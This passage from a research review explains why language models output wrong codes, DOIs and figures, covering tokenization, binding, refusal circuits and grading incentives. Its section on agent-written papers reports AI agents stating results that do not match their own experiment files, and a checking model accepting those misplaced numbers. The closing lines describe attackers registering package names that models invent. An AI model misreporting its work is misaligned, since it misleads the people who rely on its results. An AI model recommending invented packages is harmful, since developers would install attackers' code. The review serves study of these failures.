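All seven tasks involve calculation, and no one seems to have tested whether wrong DOIs or database codes contain too many small digits. The effect would probably be small for GO codes, since most of GPT-4's wrong GO codes were real ones it had probably memorized. Invented codes would be a better test. Researchers would have to compare them with real codes from the same database rather than with Benford's law, since GO and HPO codes often start with zeros.

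### How much tokenization explains

The best evidence that splitting hurts accuracy comes from dates. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) scores each tokenizer by how badly it breaks up dates, with 0 for a clean split into day, month and year. For 10271606, OLMo's tokenizer scored 0.34 by splitting the date into pairs of digits, Llama 3's and GPT-4o's scored 0.40 with groups of three, and Qwen's scored 0.55 with single digits.

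They then tested how well models could answer questions containing dates. The correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.61 across six models and four periods of history, and −0.42 across six models and six date formats. But fragmentation may not be the only cause, because the models also differed in size and training, and recent dates are both less fragmented and more common in training data. Qwen2.5 7B had a higher average score than Llama 3.1 8B (57.1% against 50.3%), although its tokenizer breaks dates up more.

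Models can also recombine the pieces. For dates between 1600 and 2010, a probe could detect by layer 4 of Qwen2.5 7B whether two differently written dates were the same. In the 0.5-billion-parameter version, it could not do so until layer 12, halfway through the network.

A follow-up, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 models in five languages. The correlation between fragmentation and accuracy on date calculations was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. The researchers suggest that models see so many split dates in English that they learn to reassemble them. The web collection used for comparison has about a thousand times as much English text as Hausa text.

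The individual digit tokens in a rare code appear many times in the training data, but that particular sequence rarely appears next to the name. A different tokenizer wouldn't change that, even though a rare code is arguably more like a date in Hausa than a date in English because the model has had so few examples of it.

The results for biomedical codes also suggest that splitting isn't the main problem. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the digits of GO and HPO codes into three tokens in the same way, yet the model was about four times as accurate on GO codes. The digits of HGNC:11998 need only two tokens (119 / 98), but GPT-4o did no better on HGNC numbers than on HPO codes. The tokenizer also splits gene symbols, because it never puts letters and digits in the same token, and the model still gets nearly all of them right. Accuracy follows how often a code appears in print much more closely than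 the number of tokens.

Models can memorize codes whether they write one digit per token or three. The Llama 2 model that learned nearly the whole HPO writes one, and GPT-4, which had memorized many of the most popular GO codes, writes three.

In a similar example from chemistry, *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) tested seven models on 896 drugs, identifying each by its name or by its SMILES string, a line of letters and symbols that spells out the molecule's structure. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a model specialized in chemistry, correctly stated what a drug treats 38.8% of the time when given the name, but only 2.1% of the time when given the string. It could evidently read the strings, because it correctly said whether the molecule contained a benzene ring 94.6% of the time when given the string, compared with 76.7% when given the name.

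The same model could write the correct name for 62 of the molecules when given the string. For those molecules, it correctly said what the drug treats only 3.2% of the time when given the string, compared with 40.3% when given the name. Across six models, adding the name to the question recovered 92% to 99% of the lost accuracy. The models could process the string but hadn't connected it to the facts they had learned about the drug. This evidence is only suggestive for DOIs, because these tests go from a code to a fact, while a user who wants a DOI needs the model to go from a paper to a code.

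Tokenization could still affect how quickly a model learns a code. It affects how models learn arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models learning to add six-digit numbers developed circular digit representations when each number was two tokens, but not when it was one. Singh and Strouse propose training the same model on the same data with different ways of splitting numbers. To extend this test to identifiers, researchers could add invented names and codes to the data and compare how many repetitions each model needs to learn them.

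## Attaching the right number to the right item

A model doesn't need to recall a number that is in its prompt, but it still has to pick the right one. Suppose a prompt reads "Alice takes 40 mg, Bob takes 25 mg and Carol takes 50 mg. How much does Bob take?" Any of the three doses would be a plausible answer, so the model has to keep track of which dose belongs to which patient. This is called attribute binding. A model that fails at it answers with Alice's or Carol's dose instead of Bob's.

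### Swapping the tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding mainly in Meta's LLaMA 30B. A typical prompt stated that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for Bob's city. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same tag, a vector that it adds to whatever else it represents about them. In the dose example, this would mean

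*vector at "Bob" = Bob + tag 2*

*vector at "25 mg" = 25 mg + tag 2*

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the dose whose tag matches his.

They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples. They could then swap the tags without changing the countries by adding this difference to one country's vector and subtracting it from the other's. They did the same with the people.

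| Tags swapped | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model mix up the two people almost every time, and swapping both sets restored the right answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The answers also barely changed when Feng and Steinhardt altered the positions that the model assigned to the words.

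The tags also have to be different enough from each other. In LLaMA 13B, giving two pairs similar tags reduced accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing between two answers. A long list of patients needs many tags, so some may be similar.

These experiments used only two or three pairs. A more recent paper, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), tested for the same kind of tag with two pairs.

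### What changes in a longer list

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 3 to 20 entries. They found three ways a model retrieves an answer.

| Mechanism | How it would find Bob's dose | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Bob is second, so take the second dose | In the middle of long lists |
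| Lexical | Take the dose from the entry containing "Bob" | When the dose comes before the name, and increasingly when other text separates the entries |
| Reflexive | Follow a pointer that leads straight to "25 mg" | When the word it points to isn't in the prompt |

The reflexive mechanism is needed because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "25 mg goes to Bob", the vector at "25 mg" can't contain anything about Bob, whose name comes later. The model can instead store a pointer to "25 mg" in the vector at "Bob".

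In an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts for which each mechanism would produce a different one. In one example, the first prompt says that Ann has ale, Joe has jam, Pete has pie and Tim has tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second, Joe has ale, Ann has pie, Pete has jam and Tim has tea, and the question is about Ann. Just before the model retrieved its answer to the first prompt, they replaced the vector at the last token with the one from the second prompt. If that vector means "second entry", the model should now answer jam. If it means "Ann", the answer should be ale, and if it is a pointer to Ann's answer in the second prompt, the answer should be pie. Tea would mean that the copied vector had no effect.

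With 20 entries, position determined the answer at the start and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the others came from entries near the right position. The experiment forced the mechanisms to disagree, so this result doesn't mean that the models get 80% of such questions wrong. When two mechanisms pointed to the same entry, the model consistently gave that entry's answer.

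Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula. In words, each entry's score is

*a bell curve around the expected position + a bonus for the entry the question names + a bonus for the entry the pointer leads to*

The bell curve is wide in the middle of the list and narrow at the ends. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 when compared with the answers of a small Gemma model. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from treating all 20 entries as equally likely.

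The next table uses made-up scores for a question about the sixth patient in a list, ignoring the pointer and any patients further away.

| | Patient 4 | Patient 5 | Patient 6 | Patient 7 | Patient 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from position | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Probability if the name adds 3 to patient 6 | 2% | 4% | 88% | 4% | 2% |
| Probability if the name adds only 0.5 | 13% | 19% | 38% | 19% | 13% |

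When the signal from the name is weak, the model still favours the right patient but often gives the dose of a patient nearby in the list if it samples its answer. Long documents may weaken that signal. As the researchers added filler sentences between the entries, the lexical mechanism had less effect. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first entry.

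### How many pairs a model can keep apart

In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many pairs a list must contain before a model's accuracy falls halfway from its score on a single pair to chance. At that point, a model that nearly always gets a single pair right is wrong about half the time. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the number ranged from 3 to 24, the test's maximum. The median was 3 for models built with pre-2023 training methods and 16 for newer ones.

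Larger models didn't always handle more pairs. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs across sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Current flagship models can probably handle much longer lists, but the study didn't include any of them.

Binding gets harder when the same item has had several values, as when a doctor changes Bob's dose. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that updates a pairing when the situation changes. This updating doesn't always work. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) examined about 15,000 errors by 54 models on tests where later values compete with earlier ones. Fewer than 1% of the errors were values that had never appeared in the prompt. Many of the others were values from the wrong point in the sequence, and the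 models also often returned no value at all. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found, however, that invented values become more common when the number of updates is very high.

### Misplaced numbers in reports and papers

Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, looked for this kind of error by checking the numbers in three models' summaries of company reports, using 20 reports for each model. In a "context mismatch", the number is in the report but describes something else, such as a profit of 75 million reported in the summary as a debt.

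| Share of all numbers checked | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context mismatch | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |
| Rounding error | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Arithmetic error | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Fabricated number | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
| Total hallucinated, as reported | 6.48% | 3.97% | 5.74% |

Context mismatch was the most common type of error for every model, but the evidence is weak. The percentages correspond to about 14 mismatches among about 620 numbers, and one person did all the labelling. For Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, the four types add up to less than the reported total. The published example of a mismatch is also doubtful, because the quoted passage from the report appears to support the claim in the summary that subscriptions made up 89% of revenue in 2018.

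For *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues checked research papers written by nine AI agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, against the files from the agents' own experiments. Of 211 reported results, 53 did not match the right experiment, but the researchers found 47 of those 53 numbers elsewhere in the agent's files. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong place.

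| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | Fidelity of the baseline it was compared with |
| Error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

Some of these matches may be coincidences, because the files contain so many numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered the reported values, about 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. A number that an agent had made up could therefore easily have counted as misplaced. However, the altered values stayed close to the originals, so they may have been more likely to match than a completely invented number would be. The fidelity of 0.9992 is unlikely to be a coincidence, since it matches a value of the same measure to four decimal places, but the 1.57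 seconds could well be one.

The cause is also uncertain. The agents worked for hours and produced many files, so an agent may have opened the wrong file or written a script that read the wrong column. Neither mistake would involve mixing up numbers that appeared together in the prompt.

*FinanceComplexQA* (2026) describes similar mistakes, in which models found the right table but read the wrong row, or found the right company but the wrong period. Simple extraction can be much more reliable. In *Dementia-R1* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made only 11 errors when extracting 600 test scores from clinical notes. In some of those errors, the model assigned a real score to the wrong visit.

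Misplacement isn't the main problem in every kind of text. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that 95% of the unfaithful statements in book summaries added something that wasn't in the book, and only 5% misrepresented its contents. Books are mostly prose, whereas a financial report has hundreds of figures that a model could confuse.

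### Errors on tables and graphs

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, examined the internal workings of models as they answered questions from supplied facts. In the main experiment, Llama 2 7B answered 5,000 questions. Each prompt contained up to 20 facts from a film database, such as a film's release year, and always included the facts needed for the answer.

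For each answer, the researchers measured how much of the model's attention went to the facts that directly linked the question to the answer. They also measured how similar the model's vectors were, as it wrote, to those of the supporting facts. They split the answers at the median of each measure, and then repeated the analysis with two-step questions and with questions about tables.

| Attention to the linking facts | Similarity to the supporting facts | Wrong, one step | Wrong, two steps | Wrong, tables |
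|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models make more errors when they concentrate on a shortcut and when their later layers don't use the supplied facts. On one-step questions, low similarity went with more errors, but the correlations with correctness were weak (−0.05 for attention and 0.15 for similarity). The link between low similarity and errors was less consistent on two-step questions, and the model got most of the table questions wrong in every group.

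Low similarity may also result from the error. When a model is writing the wrong year, its vector will be less like that of the fact containing the right year. The researchers controlled for shared wording, but they didn't test whether changing the vectors improved the answers. They also didn't separate misplaced values from invented ones, so the study is only indirect evidence about binding.

### Why this doesn't explain codes recalled from memory

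GPT-4o got more than nine in ten HPO codes wrong when Pericharla and colleagues asked it questions like "What is the HPO identifier for ataxia?" That question contains one term and no codes, so the prompt has no pairs for the model to mix up. Feng and Steinhardt point out that a model binds items in a prompt through its temporary vectors but recalls facts from its parameters.

Binding could still contribute to errors when a model writes several codes in one answer. If it lists 20 terms and then their codes, or considers several candidate codes in its thinking, it has to keep the codes apart just as it would with codes a user supplied. This is an inference, since the binding experiments didn't use codes.

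### Interference between stored items

A separate hypothesis is that similar items interfere with each other in the parameters. In the simplest kind of associative memory, what comes out for "tremor" is

*tremor's code × strength of its link + ataxia's code × strength of its link × similarity of "ataxia" to "tremor" + the same for every other term*

Suppose the similarity between tremor and ataxia is 0.6, and training has made ataxia's link to its code twice as strong because that code is more common. When the model is asked for tremor's code, the correct code gets a weight of 1 and ataxia's gets 1.2, so the model gives the wrong one. This interference would damage exact identifiers but not the general facts that tremor and ataxia share. A trained network can learn to cancel some of the overlap, so the real effect may be smaller.

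Experiments on editing facts show that similar names can overlap inside a model. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) found that the first layer of four models processed "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" almost identically. Editing a model to change Mayakovsky's native language to French also changed Bukovsky's to French. Much of the overlap in the first layer may come from the names' shared ending, because the model has not yet fully combined the parts of each name. Stored facts generally overlapped less in larger models.

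*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) compared how models represent groups of facts in English and ten other languages. Within a language, models generally recalled facts less accurately for topics with more overlap. This is only a correlation across broad topics, and something else may make those topics difficult. The results of Smith and colleagues are also consistent with interference but don't establish it.

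GPT-4's wrong GO codes often belonged to related concepts, as we would expect if interference caused the errors. But a model that had never stored the link between a concept and its code could also pick a related code from its general knowledge of the subject.

The most detailed experiment found a different kind of confusion, between facts about the same subject. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* trained small models on 16 random facts about each of 4,096 subjects, more than they could store. Between 84% and 89% of the errors were confusions that the theory predicted, and in nearly all of these the model gave another fact about the same subject. Only a few percent of errors came from similar subjects or similar answers. When the largest of these models got a question wrong, it typically ranked the right answer third among the 4,096 candidates, so it had stored some trace of that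 answer.

If real models worked the same way, they would give tremor's ICD-10 code when asked for its HPO code, rather than ataxia's HPO code. But the required format would rule out most such mistakes, whereas in the experiment every answer was valid for every question. The facts were also random, so no subjects were related the way movement disorders are. So the result doesn't rule out interference between related codes, but it gives little direct support for it.

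*The Cost of Compression* (2026) offers the rival explanation that models store some facts too roughly to recover them. A model with fewer bits of memory per fact than the answer requires must get some facts wrong, even if it saw them all in training. A model that had kept only 10 of the 15.4 bits in a GO code would still have about 42 candidates to choose from. If the bits it kept identified the general subject, those candidates would be related concepts, so its errors would look much like interference.

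Researchers could separate the two explanations by training one model on 1,000 extra codes for terms similar to tremor and another on 1,000 extra codes for unrelated terms. If similarity causes the errors, the first model should get tremor's code wrong more often. If the only problem is a lack of space, both models should get it wrong about equally often.

### Why a swapped number is hard to notice

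A short biography might contain one city, one employer and one profession. A model that confused the city with the profession would write that someone was born in dentistry, which its knowledge of language makes very unlikely. In a table of 20 doses, any number could fit in any row, so that knowledge doesn't prevent swaps. The same is true of DOIs in a reference list.

Names also tend to have other connections that help a model choose between them. If a text mentions Alice's flat near the Eiffel Tower, that detail helps the model connect her with Paris. Nothing similar connects Bob with 25 mg, although knowledge of the drug can rule out an absurd dose.

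This advantage depends on how distinctive the names are. *REPAIR* (2026) found that models writing search questions for biomedical texts replaced the protein CDK4 with CDK6, and BCL2 with BCL1. Like numbers, these names are easy to confuse because changing one digit can produce another real name.

A model may also mix up long codes. If a prompt lists several HPO codes that all start with the token 000, the model has to find the right entry again after writing that token, and it could begin with one code and finish with another.

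The binding experiments can't confirm any of this, because Feng and Steinhardt and Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested mainly words, such as countries, drinks and musical instruments. To test it, someone would have to give models two versions of the same lists, one with doses and one with cities, matched for the number of tokens.

There is better evidence that models overlook such swaps when they check someone else's work. For *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers took a table of information from published studies and swapped the entries of two columns, and also swapped rows. This left 40 cells wrong. The model that checked the table missed both kinds of swap and cited page numbers to support the incorrect entries. Not all of those cells contained numbers, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same weakness with numerical results. They showed Claude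 Opus 5.5 the passages and file entries their human annotators had used, and it accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers as correct.

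## Why the model answers instead of saying it does not know

A model that doesn't know a code could leave the field blank, so not knowing doesn't fully explain why it gives a wrong one. Models do sometimes leave the field blank. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, they left out the DOI about twice as often as they got it wrong. But a model may answer even when told to respond only if it knows. Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction when they asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, and in three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

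### A signal for familiar names

The model may answer partly because of an internal signal that responds to familiar names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for several facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

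They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's vector as a sum of directions from a very large set:

*vector ≈ constant + activity₁ × direction₁ + activity₂ × direction₂ + …*

Only a few of these directions, or features, are active at any one token, so researchers can often work out what each one responds to. For every feature, Ferrando and colleagues looked at the last token of the name and computed

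*separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it*

Reversing the subtraction finds the features for unknown entities. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers and worked for players, films, cities and songs. The top feature for unknown entities was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", which is not a Beatles song.

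To test whether these features affect refusals, the researchers asked the post-trained Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined to answer. When they added the unknown-entity direction to the model's vectors, it declined nearly all of them. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write that direction, it declined far fewer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The features came from the base model, so post-training seems to have used a signal that was already there.

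The same features also affect how the model looks up facts. The attention heads that carry facts from a name to the last token attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a famous name weakened this attention, and adding the known-entity direction strengthened it. This is sensible as long as the model has the fact when it recognises the name.

The steering was very strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the ones they changed, and its effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The labels are a bigger problem for understanding errors in codes. A player counts as known even if the model gets his birth date wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the signal tracks individual facts or only names.

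### Refusal as the default

According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Anthropic's researchers found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, in which features that respond to known entities suppress a default refusal. When they gave Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him.

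In a conversation, features that push the model towards declining to answer are active by default, and features for unfamiliar names, such as Batkin, strengthen them. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers suppress the push to decline, and the model writes "Basketball". The researchers tested this by switching on the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

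They also found a case in which the circuit went wrong without their intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer the question about Karpathy too. Apparently, Karpathy's name was familiar enough to trigger an answer even without information about his papers.

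This is one example in one model, and the circuit is only part of the mechanism. Switching on the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

### A familiar item with an unfamiliar code

If recognition depends on the entity rather than the specific fact requested, it should cause particular trouble with identifiers. In Pericharla and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-4o evidently recognised nearly all the genes whose rare HGNC numbers it got wrong. That recognition would suppress a refusal whether the user asked for the gene's symbol or its HGNC number.

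| | Recognises the item | Has the code | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure item | No | No | Declines |
| Familiar item, rare code | Yes | No | False code |
| Familiar item, common code | Yes | Yes | Right code |

If this hypothesis is right, the model should give false codes most often for moderately well-known items. It should make fewer errors on general facts, because text that makes a name familiar usually also describes the thing it names.

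This is an inference, because nobody appears to have tested it on codes. Most studies of the refusal signal change the whole entity. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, created questions beyond a model's knowledge by replacing a real name with a fictional one and leaving the rest unchanged. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by asking a model for the symbols and numbers of genes for which it can recall only the symbol, then weakening the known-entity features. If the hypothesis is right, the model should start declining to give the numbers it used to invent. It would probably also decline to give some of the symbols, because the signal doesn't distinguish between the two questions.

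Some evidence shows that a model can recognize an entity and still get facts about it wrong. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* notes that Gemma confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, and that steering the entity features still works on this false fact. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured this more systematically in four Polish Bielik models. Each model answered "Who is this?" in one sentence for 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. A probe read the model's vectors just before it answered. In the second column, 1 means the probe ranked every famous athlete above every invented one, and 0.5 is chance.

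| Parameters | Famous vs invented athletes | Famous athletes described correctly, strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but it still described most of the famous athletes incorrectly, often by adding false achievements such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. An athlete counted as correctly described only if all five sampled answers passed. The strict grading exaggerates the failures a little because it also penalized answers that hit the length limit.

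However, these models declined only two of 2,520 questions, although two thirds of the questions were about obscure or invented athletes. Recognition can't have suppressed their refusals, because they almost never refused even when the athlete was obscure or invented. A model may never have learned to act on the signal.

A follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), compared twelve models from four families and found that only Gemma-4-12B refused spontaneously. Adding or subtracting a familiarity direction at one layer could raise its refusal rate from 24% to 100% for well-known entities or cut it from 73% to 0% for unknown ones. Among well-known athletes, the model mostly refused questions about those its vectors marked as less familiar. Among obscure and invented athletes, familiarity hardly predicted refusals, but vectors in the later layers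 did. Something other than familiarity must therefore contribute to whether the model refuses.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measured how well models recognise people, also found that refusals vary with the model. Models often refused when asked about groups of people that few models recognised, and almost never for the best-known groups, as the hypothesis predicts. But some models never refused and wrote a confident biography of anyone.

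### The kind of question matters too

*FactNet* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 2,000 questions about single attributes, covering dates, quantities, places and relations between entities. The model declined only 2.1% to 3.5% of them, depending on the group of languages. Among the wrong answers, 28% gave the wrong kind of date, such as a date of death for a date of birth, and 24% had the right unit but the wrong value. Low refusal rates on questions about real entities fit the hypothesis, but the study didn't measure whether the model recognized those entities, so the rates may just reflect a general tendency to answer.

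There is also evidence pointing the other way. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. All the subjects should have been equally unfamiliar, yet the models declined some kinds of question much more often than others. They tended to answer when the relation was close to linear, meaning that one fixed formula turns the vector for any subject into roughly the vector for its answer:

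*answer's vector ≈ matrix × subject's vector + constant*

The relation between a landmark and its country is highly linear, while the relation between a company and its chief executive is much less so. Across the 15 relations, models tended to answer a larger share of questions, instead of declining, when the relation was more linear (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation makes it easy for a model to produce a plausible answer even when it has no information about the subject.

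No such formula could produce arbitrary codes, since knowing the codes of other items doesn't help with a new one. If the pattern extends to codes, models should decline them more readily than countries or constellations. That would fit the many blank DOIs in Rao and Callison-Burch's results. But the evidence is correlational, and Lu and colleagues couldn't fully separate linearity from how concentrated the plausible answers are. A model could also still answer, because a code has a fixed format that it can fill without any formula. Bombieri and colleagues required an answer for every concept, so their results can't show whether models decline codes more readily.

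Familiarity may also affect which false answer a model gives once it has started answering. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer. This is partly expected, because models mostly fail when the correct answer is obscure, and most alternatives to an obscure answer are more popular. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two scientists and made fewer errors when the wrong one was more famous. With one Claude setting, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. The study attributes the errors to links between particular people and details such as awards or institutions, rather than to a general preference for famous names.

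### What grading rewards

Kalai and colleagues offer a different explanation for why models keep guessing after post-training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining to answer. A developer who picks the model with the best test results will tend to pick one that guesses.

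Suppose a model takes a 100-question test on publication years that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, and it has stored 40 of the answers. If it declines to answer the other 60 questions, it scores 40. If it can narrow each of them down to five equally likely years and guesses, it scores 52 on average, with 12 more correct answers and 48 false ones.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each mistake. For an answer with probability *p* of being right,

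*expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model does best by answering when it is confident enough and declining otherwise. The table shows the expected score for answering. (For a threshold of 75%, Kalai and colleagues give the penalty as 2, but their formula makes it 3.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50%, penalty 1 | Threshold 75%, penalty 3 | Threshold 90%, penalty 9 |
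|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.000005 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −9.0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a scale, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a decent answer containing false statements.

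The first row of the table suggests that this explanation doesn't work well for false DOIs. If the test were about DOIs instead of years, and a pattern narrowed each unknown number to 200,000 candidates, guessing on 60 unknown DOIs would add 0.0003 points, too little for any developer to notice. Grading could still matter if a model learned to guess on years and multiple-choice questions, where guessing raises the score, and then did the same with codes. It could also reward a model for trying codes it partly remembers. Both are plausible, but Kalai and colleagues didn't test either.

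They didn't train any models under different grading rules. Their proof concerns the best strategy on a test, so how well it explains the behaviour of real models depends on how much developers optimize for these benchmarks. Some models refuse often and others almost never, even though their developers face much the same benchmarks, so other factors must also affect how often a model refuses. Google reported in its Gemma 2 technical report, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, that factuality scores improved after it added training examples that encourage refusals.

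The guessing also can't start with grading. Haiku wrote "Pickleball" when it was only continuing text, and Kalai and colleagues trace the first errors to pretraining, through the singleton bound. Their argument about grading is about why later training doesn't remove those errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" acknowledges that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It ignores the size of an error, which matters for doses, and it has no category for a partial answer. A model that gave a DOI up to the journal and year and admitted that it didn't know the last digits would be more useful than one that made them up, but both would score zero on an exact-match test. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, guessing still has a better expected score than "I don't know".

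### Training a model to fill in amounts

Fine-tuning can make a model invent numbers it would otherwise have left out. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another on the same kind of writing plus about 500 financial questions and 2,000 calculations. The original model and both trained versions then summarized 240 financial texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts. The table shows how often a summary included a currency amount that the checking software could not trace to the text.

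| | All 240 texts | 120 texts without amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 96.7% |
| Also trained on questions and calculations | 90.8% | 90.0% |

The original model's 5.4% is too high, because the software flagged some amounts that it had copied correctly from company filings. (The abstract gives 98% for the last model, but the detailed results give 90.8%.)

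The models often repeated the same invented amounts. The model trained on financial writing put "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries, and the model with the extra training put "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. Li and Liu call this template injection, meaning that the models had learned that a financial summary contains certain phrases with certain figures, and wrote them whatever the text contained. In one case, a summary reported a company's 142% growth as 11 to 14%.

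Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the invented amounts. On a separate test of 50 financial calculations, the original model never came within 1% of the right answer, yet it invented far fewer amounts in its summaries than the two models trained on financial writing.

Li and Liu also argue that the content of the extra training, rather than the amount, caused the damage. A model trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone invented amounts in 64.6% of summaries, compared with 90.8% for the model whose training included questions and calculations. But the first model often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented amounts, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of the questions and calculations. Compared with the ordinary model trained on financial writing, the increase is only about 8 points.

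This experiment used one small model and a particular training recipe, so the percentages are weak evidence about other models. Kalai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a more mixed result, in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. Still, something similar could happen with identifiers. If every reference in a training set has a DOI, a model may learn that the field always contains one without learning enough DOIs to fill it correctly. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to test by leaving some fields blank in the training examples.

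### Packages that don't exist

An install command must give a software package's exact name, because one wrong character makes the command fail or fetch something else. Attackers exploit this by registering names that models tend to invent, so that a developer who follows a model's advice installs the attacker's code.

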